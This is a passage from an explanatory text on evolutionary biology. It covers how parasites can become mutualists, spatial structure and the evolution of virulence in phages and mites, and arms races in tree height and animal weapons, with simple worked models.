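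The usual theory predicts harmful phages in the last row and the most helpful ones in the first, but neither appeared. The phage was probably lost under mostly vertical transmission because a dividing cell sometimes fails to pass on a copy, and without newcomers the phage has few chances to make up those losses. In a mathematical model of the experiment, even a helpful phage could disappear when it stayed in more than 90% of the cells.

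When Shapiro and colleagues put the phages that had evolved alongside their bacteria into the original bacteria, growth slowed and the density fell below that of uninfected cells. The bacteria that had evolved with these phages grew well with them, probably because they had evolved to tolerate harmful effects that the original strain could not. A partner that is harmless or helpful to one host may therefore be a parasite of another.

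The researchers could not compare the same evolved bacteria with and without the phage, because the drug most likely to remove the phage would also have removed other DNA that the bacteria needed to grow. As a group, the infected populations grew faster than the bacteria that had evolved alone, but part of this difference could come from changes in the bacteria themselves.

In a second experiment, *Evolution of mutualism from parasitism in experimental virus populations* (2018) tested whether six of the evolved phages, now harmful, could become mutualists again. "In almost every case, they did," Shapiro told the student newspaper at Yale University, where he had done the work (Yale Daily News' *Yale researchers show that mutualism can come from parasitism* (2018)). This is direct evidence that a harmful pairing can become beneficial. But the phage's ancestor had already been helpful in the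 same conditions, so the result may be weak evidence about parasites with no such history.

### *Wolbachia* in Californian fruit flies

The clearest natural example is *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live inside insect cells and pass from mothers to offspring through the egg. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, when an infected male mates with an uninfected female, many of her eggs fail to hatch. The infection protects the eggs of infected females from this effect.

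This sabotage lets *Wolbachia* spread even when it harms the flies that carry it. In the field, about 55% as many eggs hatch from an incompatible mating as from a normal one. If 94% of males are infected, only about 58% as many of an uninfected female's eggs hatch as would if no males were infected. An infected female can lay 20% fewer eggs than an uninfected one and still leave more offspring. One strain spread more than 700 kilometres northwards through California in this way during the 1980s and early 1990s.

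Two competing variants of *Wolbachia* protect their carriers' eggs equally well, so the sabotage gives neither an advantage over the other. The variant whose carriers lay more eggs, or pass it on more reliably, should win.

Weeks, Turelli and colleagues (2007), in *From Parasite to Mutualist*, found such a change in under 20 years. In earlier laboratory tests, infected females laid about 19% fewer eggs than uninfected ones. Among flies collected in 2004, infected females laid about 10% more, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 18.2%. Only three of the eleven fly lines showed a significant advantage individually, probably in part because egg numbers vary widely.

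To find out whether the fly or the bacterium had changed, the researchers bred flies that combined 1988 *Wolbachia* with 2004 fly genes, and 2004 *Wolbachia* with 1988 fly genes. The number of eggs a female laid depended on which *Wolbachia* she carried, with no detectable effect from her own genes. Partial sequences of two genes from the 2004 bacteria matched the 1988 strain exactly, and the old and new bacteria were fully compatible, so a different strain had probably not replaced the 1988 one.

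The speed is plausible. Weeks and colleagues estimated that the better variants had an advantage of about 5% per generation, and the flies had gone through about 200 generations. In that time, a variant that started in one infected fly in 10,000 would spread to about 63% of infected flies. With an advantage of 1%, it would still be very rare.

The evidence from wild flies is weaker. Infected females caught in 1988 and 1989 laid on average 8% fewer eggs than uninfected ones, while those caught in 1992 and 1993 laid 3% more. The difference between the two periods was just short of statistical significance, and Weeks and colleagues had no newer egg counts from wild-caught females.

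*Wolbachia* had become useful to the female flies that carried it, but it still killed the offspring of uninfected females, and this effect was as strong in the newer flies as in those from 1988. Theory predicts this, because selection among *Wolbachia* variants favours those that help infected mothers and does not directly weaken their effect on uninfected ones.

### When vertical transmission makes things worse

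The formula with v in it treats the host's recovery rate as fixed. Shillcock and colleagues let the host evolve too, and vertical transmission could then make the parasite more harmful. Hosts have more reason to invest in fast recovery when a parent that stays infected may pass the infection to its young. But a parasite that the host will soon clear loses less future transmission by killing it. In the earlier example, vertical transmission reduced the best a from 0.04 to 0.03. If hosts respond by raising g from 0.03 to 0.06, the best a becomes 0.06, higher than the 0.04 without vertical transmission.

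In the full model, infected hosts that recover faster also produce fewer young. Shillcock and colleagues compared no vertical transmission with full vertical transmission, where all the young of infected parents inherit the infection. Their numerical comparisons suggested that when full vertical transmission led to a stable outcome, parasites killed faster and hosts recovered faster than with none. For some parameter values, the outcome also depended on the starting point. If both sides began mild, they became milder still, but a sufficiently harmful parasite or a strong enough immune response could start an escalation.

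In the model, vertical transmission was more likely to make parasites benign when extra harm brought little extra horizontal transmission, when recovery greatly reduced the host's fitness, and when the host population could grow quickly. The model probably overstates how much vertical transmission reduces the conflict, because it assumes that a parasite can infect the host's young without doing any harm. Shillcock and colleagues also cite some experimental support for the host's response. Pagán and coworkers forced a plant virus to spread vertically and found that the plants evolved resistance.

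Another objection is that horizontal transmission can encourage mutualism by increasing the benefits a partner provides. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* (Shapiro and Turner, 2014) shows this with a model. The Hawaiian bobtail squid, for instance, takes up glowing bacteria from the sea, and dim bacteria are worse at colonising it. Brighter bacteria are both more useful to the squid and better at infecting it, so selection for infecting new hosts also increases the benefit. Vertical transmission weakens this effect because it leaves fewer uninfected hosts to compete for.

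Shapiro and Turner describe three ways in which usefulness and infectiousness can go together. The same genes may affect both, hosts may admit only helpful partners, or the partner may feed on the host's toxic waste and multiply faster by removing it. The M13 experiment fits their model in one respect, since growth improved most clearly when a few newcomers allowed some horizontal transmission. But the researchers did not show that the phages' ability to infect newcomers and their effect on growth shared a cause.

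Theorists disagree about whether a parasite must become milder before it can become a mutualist. *Evolution of symbiosis with resource allocation from fecundity to survival* models effects on survival and reproduction separately, while earlier models combined them. In its model, a mutualism can arise from parasitism only if the parasite exploits its host heavily and helping is costly. This shows that the usual sequence of less harm followed by mutual benefit is not the only one possible, but it does not show which sequence is more common in nature.

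### Where mutualists came from

Family trees of bacteria provide some evidence about the usual route to mutualism. *The evolution of transmission mode* describes a survey by Sachs and colleagues of 127 kinds of bacteria that live with hosts. Of these, 108 spread horizontally, 14 vertically and five in both ways. Eleven of the 14 vertically transmitted kinds were mutualists and three were parasites, which fits the idea that vertical transmission goes with cooperation. But the survey concentrated on mutualists and most of the bacteria in it still spread horizontally, so vertical transmission is clearly not necessary for a mutualism.

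The survey also found that free-living forms came before those that live with hosts, and that horizontal transmission came before vertical transmission. Vertical transmission may often have evolved late, in some cases after the partners had begun cooperating. If so, it could help preserve a mutualism that it did not create.

One example is *Zoothamnium niveum*, a giant single-celled organism that forms feather-like colonies on sunken wood and decaying plants. Sulphur-eating bacteria cover each colony and travel with the cells that leave to found new ones. Bright, Espada-Hinojosa and colleagues (2014) report in *The giant ciliate Zoothamnium niveum and its thiotrophic epibiont Candidatus Thiobios zoothamnicoli* that the bacterium's closest relatives are mostly free-living. This family tree does not require a parasitic ancestor, though a single gene was not enough to settle the exact relationships.

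Other mutualists do have harmful relatives. Clayton, Oakeson and colleagues (2012), in *A Novel Human-Infection-Derived Bacterium Provides Insights into the Evolutionary Origins*, found that a bacterium isolated from a human infection was closely related to the helpful bacteria in several insects. Those helpful bacteria had evolved from relatives of this opportunistic pathogen more than once. The aphid bacterium *Serratia symbiotica* has both mutualistic and pathogenic strains. *Vertical Transmission at the Pathogen-Symbiont Interface* treats the ability to enter aphid embryos as a key step between the two ways of life.

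These cases make the parasitic route plausible for some insects, but a family tree rarely shows what an ancestor did to its host. A bacterium that can infect a wounded person may also live well outside any host. Its descendants in insects could count as evidence for either a parasitic or a free-living origin, depending on how a biologist classifies the bacterium.

Parasitism can be hard to tell from mutualism even in living animals, as a parasite of the Asian tiger mosquito shows. Girard, Laÿs and colleagues (2026), in *Mutualism in disguise*, studied *Ascogregarina taiwanensis*, which harms its host when food is scarce or the infection is heavy. Mothers shed it into the water where they lay their eggs. When larvae grew up in that water, 89% became infected, compared with 12% when the researchers moved the eggs to sterile water. The parasite can therefore spread to a mother's own young, but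 also to any other larvae in the water.

Infected mothers made better use of the protein in their blood meals. They laid about as many eggs as uninfected mothers, and their larvae were 8.4% larger. This benefit makes evolutionary sense, because a parasite that reaches a new generation through the mother's egg-laying site gains when she breeds successfully. But Girard and colleagues found parasitic and mutualistic traits together, and did not observe the relationship changing from one to the other. They note that direct observations of vertical transmission turning a parasite into a mutualist are still rare.

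### Mutualisms that break down

Partners in an established mutualism still have conflicting interests, because each gains by contributing less as long as the other keeps helping. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* therefore treats breakdown as always possible. A harmless partner can also become dangerous in a new host. Most *Rickettsia* bacteria are inherited partners of insects and other invertebrates, but some later became pathogens of vertebrates, which they infect through invertebrate bites.

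Inheritance does not rule out harm in the same host either. Some strains of *Wolbachia* benefit the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, but one strain multiplies out of control and shortens the fly's life. Chrostek and Teixeira (2015), in *Mutualism Breakdown by Amplification of Wolbachia Genes*, traced the difference to a stretch of eight genes. They selected fly lines whose *Wolbachia* had different numbers of copies of it. The more copies the bacteria had, the more they multiplied and the sooner the flies died.

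The strain still passed from mother to offspring, so the harm did not depend on a return to horizontal transmission. When transmission is vertical, a parasite's success depends on how many offspring its host leaves, and only indirectly on how long the host lives. If the bacteria kill a fly after she has laid most of her eggs, they lose very little transmission.

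## Separation in space: local collapse and overall persistence

A parasite that destroys its local hosts can still survive if it reaches hosts elsewhere. Predators and prey can also persist across a region even if they collapse wherever they meet, as long as the collapses happen at different times. A *metapopulation* is a set of local populations linked by migration, each of which can die out and start again from migrants.

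### Too little migration and too much

The ecologist Richard Levins introduced the term in 1969, for a model of insect pests in farm fields. Suppose that local populations die out at a rate e, and that each one would found c new populations a year if all other sites were empty. If p is the share of sites that have a population, then

change in p per year = cp(1 − p) − ep

The first term is the founding of new populations, which requires both a source of migrants and an empty site for them to settle. The second is local extinction. The two balance when

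p = 1 − e/c

If a typical population lasts ten years, e is 0.1. With c at 0.4, about 75% of sites have a population at any time, although none of these populations lasts long. If c falls below 0.1, populations die out faster than migrants can replace them, and the species disappears everywhere.

By this formula more migration is always better, but the formula assumes that sites collapse independently. If ten populations each have an independent 10% chance of dying out in a given year, the chance that all ten die out that year is one in ten billion. Heavy migration removes this protection, because predators from a crowded site move into the others and populations at all the sites start to rise and fall together. If the ten sites always collapse together, the chance of losing all of them that year is 10%.

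The effect also depends on which animals move and why. *Stability Implications of Dispersal Linked Ecological Models* (Jones, 1975) describes the biologist John Maynard Smith's finding that sites synchronize if prey leave places crowded with prey, or if predators leave places crowded with predators. Sites do not synchronize when prey move to flee from predators.

### Huffaker's mites

Early attempts to keep predators and prey together in the laboratory usually failed. In 1934 the Russian ecologist Georgii Gause could keep a single-celled predator and its prey alive together only by adding more prey from time to time.

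Huffaker's *Experimental studies on predation* (1958) was the first to show that space could help predators and prey coexist. It used a mite that feeds on oranges and a second mite that eats the first. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Populations of consumers and consumed populations fluctuate in regular cycles* describes the trials. Huffaker laid out oranges and rubber balls on trays, usually starting with 20 female prey and adding two female predators 11 days later. Without predators, the prey levelled off at between 5,500 and 8,000 mites. When predators were added, they multiplied, ate all the prey and starved. Spreading the oranges further apart only delayed the collapse.

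Huffaker then made it easier for the prey to move than for the predators. The predators walk, while the prey can drift through the air on silk threads, so he slowed the predators with a maze of Vaseline and added wooden pegs for the prey to launch from. The two species then went through three population cycles in eight months. Predators wiped out the prey on one orange after another, but by then some prey had already reached oranges without predators.

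Three cycles are a clear improvement on one, but they don't show that the mites could have coexisted indefinitely. The successful tray also differed from the failures in several ways, including that it had more oranges than most and that Huffaker had put prey on every orange at the start, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Maynard Smith later simulated predators and prey in a grid of 25 cells. According to Jones, coexistence was more likely when prey were highly mobile and had some refuge, predators migrated for only a limited period, and there were many cells.

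A later experiment casts some doubt on the usual explanation. *Habitat structure and population persistence in an experimental community* (2001) used bean plants, a mite that eats them and a predatory mite. Both mite populations collapsed on isolated plants and in an undivided group of 90 plants, but persisted when the researchers divided the habitat. Yet the researchers' modelling found that the spatial structure of the populations had not contributed to persistence. The divisions seem to have helped by making outbreaks of prey harder for the predators to find. The same could be true of Huffaker's Vaseline, in which case a less efficient predator might have kept both populations going as well as the patchwork of oranges did.

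### Prudent and rapacious phages

Huffaker studied how many mites survived, but migration can also change which traits evolve. In 2006 a team led by Benjamin Kerr, who is not the Kerr of the myxoma studies, demonstrated this by distributing *Escherichia coli* and the phage T4 across a large network of small wells. The contest tended to end in extinction within a single well, but both could persist across the network because migration brought bacteria to empty wells and phages to wells where bacteria had grown back.

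Kerr's team varied the pattern of migration, whereas earlier experiments had varied the amount. Bacteria and phages could move only between nearby wells under restricted migration, but between any two wells in the network under unrestricted migration.

Unrestricted migration favoured phages that entered and left their hosts quickly, which the team called *rapacious*, while restricted migration favoured *prudent* phages, which were less infectious and less virulent. Rapacious phages displaced prudent ones when the two types shared a well, but prudent phages were more productive when each type had a well to itself, because rapacious phages soon ran out of bacteria. The result under unrestricted migration was a *tragedy of the commons*, in which the better competitors leave less for everyone, including themselves.

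Four years later, the same group traced rapacity to mutations in a single gene, *rI* (Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues 2010, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*). In ordinary T4, this gene helps delay the bursting of an infected bacterium when more phages attack it, giving the phages inside more time to multiply. The mutants lack this delay. They were more common under unrestricted migration, and the mutations alone could account for the link between competing well and producing fewer phages. Because one mutation is enough, rapacious phages can easily arise again in a prudent population, which stays prudent only while the pattern of migration keeps selecting against them.

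Bashey (2007) points out that the phages in the 2006 experiment showed restraint by infecting fewer hosts, not by exploiting each host more gently. The same was true of a virus of insect larvae, which became less infectious when its hosts could not move far. The *rI* mutations suggest that, in T4 at least, how the phage exploited each host also mattered.

### Why overuse can harm the strain responsible

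*Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* (Nahum, Harding and Kerr, 2011) treats restrained use of a shared resource as a form of altruism. A restrained phage leaves bacteria alive for other phages to infect. This benefits its own strain if those phages are mostly its descendants, but helps its competitors if they are unrelated.

Some invented numbers show where the balance lies. Suppose that a well produces 100 phages if it contains only the prudent strain and 40 if it contains only the rapacious one. A well with both produces 50, of which 45 are rapacious and 5 prudent. Both strains are equally common, and a fraction s of the wells that each one occupies also contain the other. The average output per well is then

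- prudent strain: 100(1 − s) + 5s
- rapacious strain: 40(1 − s) + 45s

The prudent strain does better as long as fewer than 60% of wells are shared. With 20% shared, it produces 81 phages per well and the rapacious strain 41. With 80% shared, it produces 24 and the rapacious strain 44. The prudent strain loses in every shared well in both cases, so which strain does better overall depends on how often they meet. Restricted migration keeps the share of shared wells low because the phages arriving in a well come from neighbouring wells, which often contain the same strain.

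This advantage can fade because a rapacious mutant that arises in a well of prudent phages tends to take over. *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* therefore notes that phages have to disperse and found new populations often enough that such mutants have no time to spread. Local extinction can help by clearing wells that rapacious phages have taken over, which leaves room for migrants from more productive wells.

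In *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies*, Berngruber, Lion and Gandon (2015) tested the role of space with λ, another phage of *E. coli*. It can kill its host, or insert its DNA into the bacterium's genome and pass to the daughter cells. The ordinary phage kills about 40% of newly infected cells, while a virulent mutant kills 96%. The researchers put equal numbers of cells infected with each type onto a layer of uninfected bacteria, then left the layer undisturbed or mixed it to varying degrees. They transferred the infection to a fresh layer each day for three days, with six replicates of each treatment.

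In the undisturbed layers, the virulent mutant's fitness relative to the ordinary phage fell about a hundredfold after the first transfer. In the layers mixed most thoroughly, with liquid on top, it rose about fivefold. Mixing brought the mutant new hosts. Without mixing, it did badly because it used up the bacteria around it and because cells that carried the ordinary phage were immune to further infection.

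The experiment lasted only three days, and the researchers' model suggests that the longer-term outcome may differ. In the model, the virulent strain gained ground at first at every level of mixing, while uninfected hosts were plentiful. Separation greatly reduced this early success. Once uninfected hosts became scarce, the milder strain gained ground at every level of mixing, so scarcity could favour a milder parasite even without separation.

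### Where separation does not favour restraint

Limited movement can also favour less infectious phages. *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages* describes a mutation in the phage's outer shell that slowed its attachment to bacteria but did not change how long it took to burst a cell or how many new phages each cell released. The mutants cleared larger patches in a layer of bacteria, and each patch contained more phages per unit of area. In the researchers' model, this happens because phages that attach more slowly travel further before they infect anything, which has little to do with sparing hosts.

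The benefit of separation may also disappear if hosts move around. *Limited role of spatial self-structuring in emergent trade-offs during pathogen evolution* (Buendía, Muñoz and Manrubia, 2018) modelled hosts on a grid, each able to infect its eight neighbours. Infectiousness and the length of infection could evolve independently, so the parasite's biology didn't stop both from rising together. While the hosts stayed put, infections formed travelling waves, and selection favoured strains that sent out waves more often, so R₀ settled at about 4.5 instead of rising to its limit of eight. When the hosts moved, the waves often broke up and the parasite evolved as it would in a well-mixed population. Dividing the hosts among several linked grids could restore the effect, because parasites without waves kept dying out locally.

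Separation can even favour parasites that kill faster. Leggett, Wild and colleagues, in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, accept that spatial structure should favour low transmission, but argue that low transmission can also result from exploiting each host heavily, whereas the usual prediction equates it with mildness. If several strains share a host, the one that uses it up fastest may outcompete the others, even though it then infects fewer new hosts. In their experiments with phages, a shortage of hosts favoured strains that killed faster and transmitted less.

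Most of these models also assume that every site is alike. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence and infectiousness* drops that assumption. In its model, selection always favours more virulent parasites when local populations differ randomly in how fast hosts move, breed or lose immunity, or in how many hosts a site can support. Real landscapes nearly always have such differences. Their effect does not necessarily outweigh that of limited movement, but results from a plate of identical wells may overstate how restrained parasites are in the wild.

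### The geographic mosaic

The geographic mosaic theory of the American biologist John Thompson starts from the observation that the same trait can be useful in one place and useless or harmful in another. Thompson calls places where selection is reciprocal *hotspots* and places where it is not *coldspots*. A place can be a coldspot because only one of the two species lives there, or because they meet without affecting each other's survival or breeding. The theory also includes gene flow, the movement of genes between populations as individuals migrate and breed.

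Gene flow can stall an arms race even when escalation has no drawbacks. Suppose selection in a hotspot adds one unit of defence per generation, animals in a coldspot have no defence, and a tenth of each generation's breeders in the hotspot come from the coldspot. If the defence is D at the start of a generation, selection raises it to D + 1 and the migrants dilute it to 0.9(D + 1). It stops rising when the two effects cancel out, at D = 9. If half the breeders are migrants, it stops at 1. The race then looks like a stalemate, but it would resume if the migration stopped.

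Gene flow can also carry weapons and defences into places where selection never favoured them, as may have happened with the newts of the Pacific Northwest. The traits found in a place can therefore be a poor guide to the selection acting there. An arms race can also end in one population while it continues in a neighbouring one.

This makes the theory hard to test in the field, because biologists need to know the local selection, gene flow and history of each population. The biologists Forde and Bohannan ran a laboratory version, according to UC Santa Cruz, where Thompson worked. They grew bacteria and viruses in a series of culture tubes with different nutrient levels. Some tubes stayed isolated, while in others Forde regularly moved a pipetteful from each tube to the next. This gene flow changed how the bacteria and viruses coevolved, and how well they were adapted to each other varied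 from tube to tube and over time.

*Source-sink migration of natural enemies drives local maladaptation of victim populations* reports a second example, in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Without phages, bacteria evolving at 10°C grew better in the cold over time, though less so when bacteria kept arriving from a population at 28°C, their optimal temperature. With phages present, the bacteria showed no significant adaptation to the cold. The researchers attribute this to phages migrating from the warmer populations, where phages thrive.

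### Migration can speed up a race

Separation also affects the speed of an arms race, because migrants bring new variants for selection to act on. Morgan, Brockhurst and colleagues (2007), in *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites*, measured this with *P. fluorescens* and its phage Φ2. They let 18 populations evolve separately for six transfers so that they would diverge. They then started six tubes from each population, one at each of six migration rates from zero to 50% per transfer, and grouped the tubes in threes. For another twelve transfers, bacteria and phages migrated together between the tubes in each group.

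Without migration, bacteria were most resistant to the phages in their own tube. Migration gave the phages an advantage whose size did not depend on the migration rate. When the researchers tested each side against opponents from all the treatments, the phages' infectivity rose with migration up to about 1% and then levelled off. The bacteria's resistance peaked at 1% and then declined.

Morgan and colleagues think the phages gained more because they had less variation. Phage populations in this system were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than bacterial ones, though phages often outnumber bacteria elsewhere. Resistance declined at high migration rates for a different reason. Some bacteria in an isolated tube may resist more types of phage than they currently need to, which slows their growth but could help them later. With heavy migration, a faster-growing type with just enough resistance for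 the moment can spread to every tube and displace them.

These results come from the early, escalating part of the contest. Morgan and colleagues suggest that migration supplies more useful mutations, which could let the escalation go further before its drawbacks reverse it.

In a more natural community, isolation apparently stopped the phages from evolving. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities* followed one kind of phage in compost microbes for 40 weeks. In closed containers, the researchers detected no evolution in the phage, despite huge outbreaks that must have killed many of its hosts. When they allowed migration between communities, existing phage types exchanged genes, and new mutations accumulated in the genes for recognising hosts. The new types spread between containers and replaced the old ones.

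Separate populations can find different ways to overcome the same defence, so keeping them apart does not always slow adaptation. *Coevolutionary training of phages can be more successful in several small, relative to single large, habitats* compared a pooled sample of phages from five small habitats with phages from one large habitat, where all the phages had coevolved with bacteria. After four transfers, the researchers found no effect of dividing the habitat. Later, the pooled phages could in some cases infect a wider range of bacteria than those from the large habitat.

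## Races between similar competitors: tree height, animal weapons and divergence

Trees in a forest compete for light and male deer compete for females, but neither lives off its rivals. In symmetric races like these, each competitor's success depends on how its height or antlers compare with its rivals'. A 20-metre tree gets plenty of light among 15-metre trees and very little among 30-metre ones.

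This rules out some of the endings that occur between predators and prey. Californian garter snakes could evolve more resistance than the newts' poison could overcome because newts don't inherit a snake's resistance. A stag with unbeatable antlers has many sons, who inherit his antlers and then have to fight each other. Once his rivals have such antlers too, his advantage is gone, and all of them are growing larger antlers without having gained on the rest.

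### How much rivals spend

Economists use a simple model for contests of this kind. Suppose that n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and that each gets a share of the prize equal to its share of the total effort. If one rival makes effort x, the others together make effort Y, and each unit of effort costs c, that rival's net gain is

Vx / (x + Y) − cx

A little more effort increases its winnings at a rate of VY/(x + Y)² and costs c, so it should stop where the two are equal. If all the rivals are alike, Y is (n − 1)x and the total effort is nx. The condition then becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = c, which gives

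x = V(n − 1) / (cn²)

Each rival spends cx, so together they spend V(n − 1)/n. The table shows the results for a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1.

| Number of rivals | Effort by each | Total spending | Net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two rivals competing for a prize worth 100 each put in 25 units of effort, which together use up half the prize's value. Five rivals use up 80% of it. If the two rivals both halved their effort to 12.5, each would still get half the prize, and its net gain would rise from 25 to 37.5. But one of them could then raise its effort to 23, take about 65% of the prize and increase its net gain to about 42, so selection would not preserve the restraint.

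The total burden does not depend on c, the burden of each unit of antler. If c doubled, stags in this model would grow antlers half as large and bear the same total burden. In the model of the cheetah and the impala, by contrast, lowering the burden of each unit of speed left both species with a heavier total burden. The results differ because success here depends on the ratio between the rivals' efforts, whereas success in a chase depended on the difference between two speeds.

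### Why forests are tall

A forest of shorter trees could catch the same sunlight with much less wood. Westoby and colleagues (2002) explain in a review that plants could be most productive by staying close to the ground, because stems take resources to build and maintain and water is harder to move higher. But a slightly taller plant could invade such low vegetation by shading it, then an even taller one could invade, and so on. In *Plant height and evolutionary games*, Falster and Westoby (2003) therefore attribute the vertical structure of the world's vegetation, which is inefficient for growth, to arms races.

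Physiologists have proposed limits on tree height, including the point at which stems, roots and leaves use up everything that photosynthesis produces, and the difficulty of supplying water to the top. Westoby argues in a review that trees should usually stop before reaching any such limit, because extra height helps a tree only if it has neighbours to overtop. An experiment by Nagashima and Hikosaka, described in Botany One's *Height growth regulation in a crowded stand*, fits this view. They raised some potted plants above their neighbours in a dense stand, and the raised plants slowed their height growth until they were about level with the rest, although growing taller could have brought them more light.

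How far the height race goes also depends on how completely plants share the light. In an example from the University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants*, each taller type displaces a shorter one but then catches no more light than its predecessor did, because its neighbours are now equally tall. If the plants share all their light, this continues until they have nothing left for reproduction, as in evolutionary suicide. If each plant has some space to itself, part of the shade it casts falls on its own leaves, so overtopping a neighbour brings only half the benefit. The race then stops at a height where the plants can still reproduce, though less than shorter plants would.

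Crop experiments provide evidence that this kind of competition is wasteful. Gersani and coworkers grew soybeans in separate or shared pots with the same resources per plant, and those in shared pots grew more roots and produced fewer seeds. According to *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars*, a field of a single crop yields more if all the plants are short, and shorter varieties produced some of the large gains of the Green Revolution. But breeders shortened cereals mainly to stop heavily fertilised plants from falling over, so not all of that gain came from ending a race for light.

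Vain, Semchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency*, tried to breed oats and barley that compete less with their neighbours. In each of eight generations they sowed eight to ten crowded plots of each cereal and kept seed only from the plot that produced the most protein, so a plant that took resources from its neighbours gained nothing unless its whole plot did well. Yields rose above those of the first generation grown in the field, though the rise slowed, and the plants grew fewer roots. Only the barley improved relative to ordinary varieties grown in the same years. Vain and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as chance genetic changes.

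Plants of different heights coexist in real forests, but only one of the 14 models of height as a game that Falster and Westoby reviewed predicted this. Westoby's review suggests that they coexist because fires, storms and other disturbances keep restarting the race. Fast-growing trees with light wood are tallest at first, and can produce enough seed in that time to compete again after the next disturbance. Slower trees with durable stems become the tallest later, often because the faster trees above them have died and fallen apart. Climbers use other plants' stems for support, which saves them most of the energy and material needed to grow a trunk.

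### What starts a race for bigger weapons

Males in many species compete for females, but most animals have no enormous horns or antlers. In *Extreme animal weapons*, Emlen (2015) proposes that three conditions together favour such weapons: intense competition for mates, a small place or resource that females need and males can defend, and one-on-one duels between rivals instead of scrambles among many males.

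Dung beetles are a good test because some species fight inside tunnels, where only one rival can approach at a time. An earlier review, *The Evolution of Animal Weapons* (Emlen, 2008), describes a comparison of 45 genera in which large horns had evolved only in lineages that dig tunnels. Two of these lineages later lost their horns, and both also stopped tunnelling and now fight in the open while rolling balls of dung. A comparison of living species cannot show which change came first, but the losses make it harder to dismiss the link between tunnelling and large horns as an accident of ancestry.

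The contest model, like Emlen, predicts larger weapons in duels. A weapon's size depends on what each male spends, and in the table that falls from 25 with two rivals to 9 with ten, even though total spending rises. A large horn probably also helps a male less in a scramble than in a duel, which the model leaves out.

The resulting weapons can be heavy and take a lot of energy to grow. A male fiddler crab's claw can make up half his weight. *Weapons Evolve Faster Than Sperm in Bovids and Cervids* reports that horns account for up to 15% of a bighorn ram's weight, and that a moose needs up to 20% more energy while his antlers are growing. The effect on survival is harder to measure, because males in good condition can both grow large weapons and live long. *A negative association between horn length and survival* (Douhard, Crampe and colleagues, 2020) reports that in Pyrenean chamois, a goat-like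 animal, faster horn growth was associated with lower survival among males in their prime, yet males with long horns did not have noticeably shorter lives overall.

### How weapons replace fighting

Large weapons cause surprisingly few injuries. A male benefits from avoiding a fight he would lose, and his rival's weapon helps him predict the result. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, and lock antlers only if neither withdraws. Emlen found the same general pattern in crabs, shrimps, flies and fish, whose contests are most likely to become real fights when the rivals are similar in size.

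Uneven rivals also spend less in the contest model. Suppose one of two males is weaker and spends 3 units of resources per unit of effort, while the other still spends 1. The weaker male's best effort is then 6.25 and the stronger male's is 18.75, so together they spend 37.5 units of resources instead of 50.

Assessment works only if weak males can't easily imitate strong ones. Weapons usually vary more between males than any other body part, and their growth is very sensitive to food and parasites. A small male that grew huge horns would also face repeated challenges from large rivals and soon lose. If every male could easily grow large horns, rivals could learn little about a male's strength from the size of his horns. Deterrence therefore depends on large weapons taking a lot of resources to grow, which also makes the race wasteful. Deterrence saves males many fights, but they still have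 to grow the weapons.

Emlen suggests that rivals' assessment of each other has also changed the weapons. Early deer had tusks, and the first members of the cattle and antelope family had short, straight horns. Later species often had larger and more elaborate weapons that were better for comparing strength than for stabbing. But weapons may become harder to compare as they grow. Miller, Cram and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an integrated understanding of animal weapons*, point out that animals often judge differences in proportion to size. A two-centimetre gap is easier to see between horns of 10 and 12 centimetres than between horns of 80 and 82.

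Fighting has certainly not disappeared. A meta-analysis by Lane covering 74 species found that weapons were damaged at an average rate of 9.4%.

Biologists first explained restraint in animal fights by the threat of retaliation. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price modelled animals that begin with harmless displays and fight dangerously only if the opponent does. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, think Cold War theories of deterrence probably inspired this strategy, since Price knew them well. But they conclude from later work that the threat of retaliation matters less than how much a loser can still gain by staying alive. A stag that withdraws may breed next year, whereas a young honeybee queen who fails to inherit the colony has no other chance, so queens fight to the death. Male fig wasps also fight dangerously, with jaws that have evolved to maim and kill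 and show no trend towards display. They injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge from each fig.

### Other ways to win, and the loss of weapons

A male that can't win a duel may still find a mate. Small male dung beetles dig side tunnels that reach the female without passing the large male at the entrance. In other species, small males look like females and get past their rivals. Emlen describes bees, wasps and ants with two kinds of male. Wingless fighters with large jaws stay where they were born and compete for the females there, while winged males leave and mate elsewhere.

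These tactics make weapons less valuable. If sneaking males father a fifth of the young, the prize for two duelling males falls from 100 to 80, and each male's best effort in the model falls from 25 to 20. Sneaking can therefore limit weapons without ending the race, as long as guarding a female still benefits the male.

A change in where or how animals fight can have a larger effect. In most stag beetle species with large jaws, males fight over sap on exposed tree trunks. Males of one species seem to have started fighting inside hollow trees instead, and their jaws became smaller. Miller and colleagues report that lineages lose weapons about as readily as they evolve more elaborate ones, and say that heat, parasites or a change of habitat can make a weapon do its owner more harm than good. A growing burden doesn't guarantee that a weapon will be lost, though, because animals may instead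 evolve ways to cope with it, such as changes in physiology or behaviour that make heavy horns easier to carry.

### Why competing species tend to diverge

The contest model helps explain why Dawkins and Krebs expected competing species to diverge instead of escalating. Two equal rivals for a prize of 100 each keep 25, so one of them would do better by moving to an uncontested resource worth 30. With five rivals, even a resource worth 5 would be an improvement, if the move itself involved no losses. A seed-eating bird may be able to switch to smaller seeds, but stags can't diverge in this way because they have no substitute for female deer.

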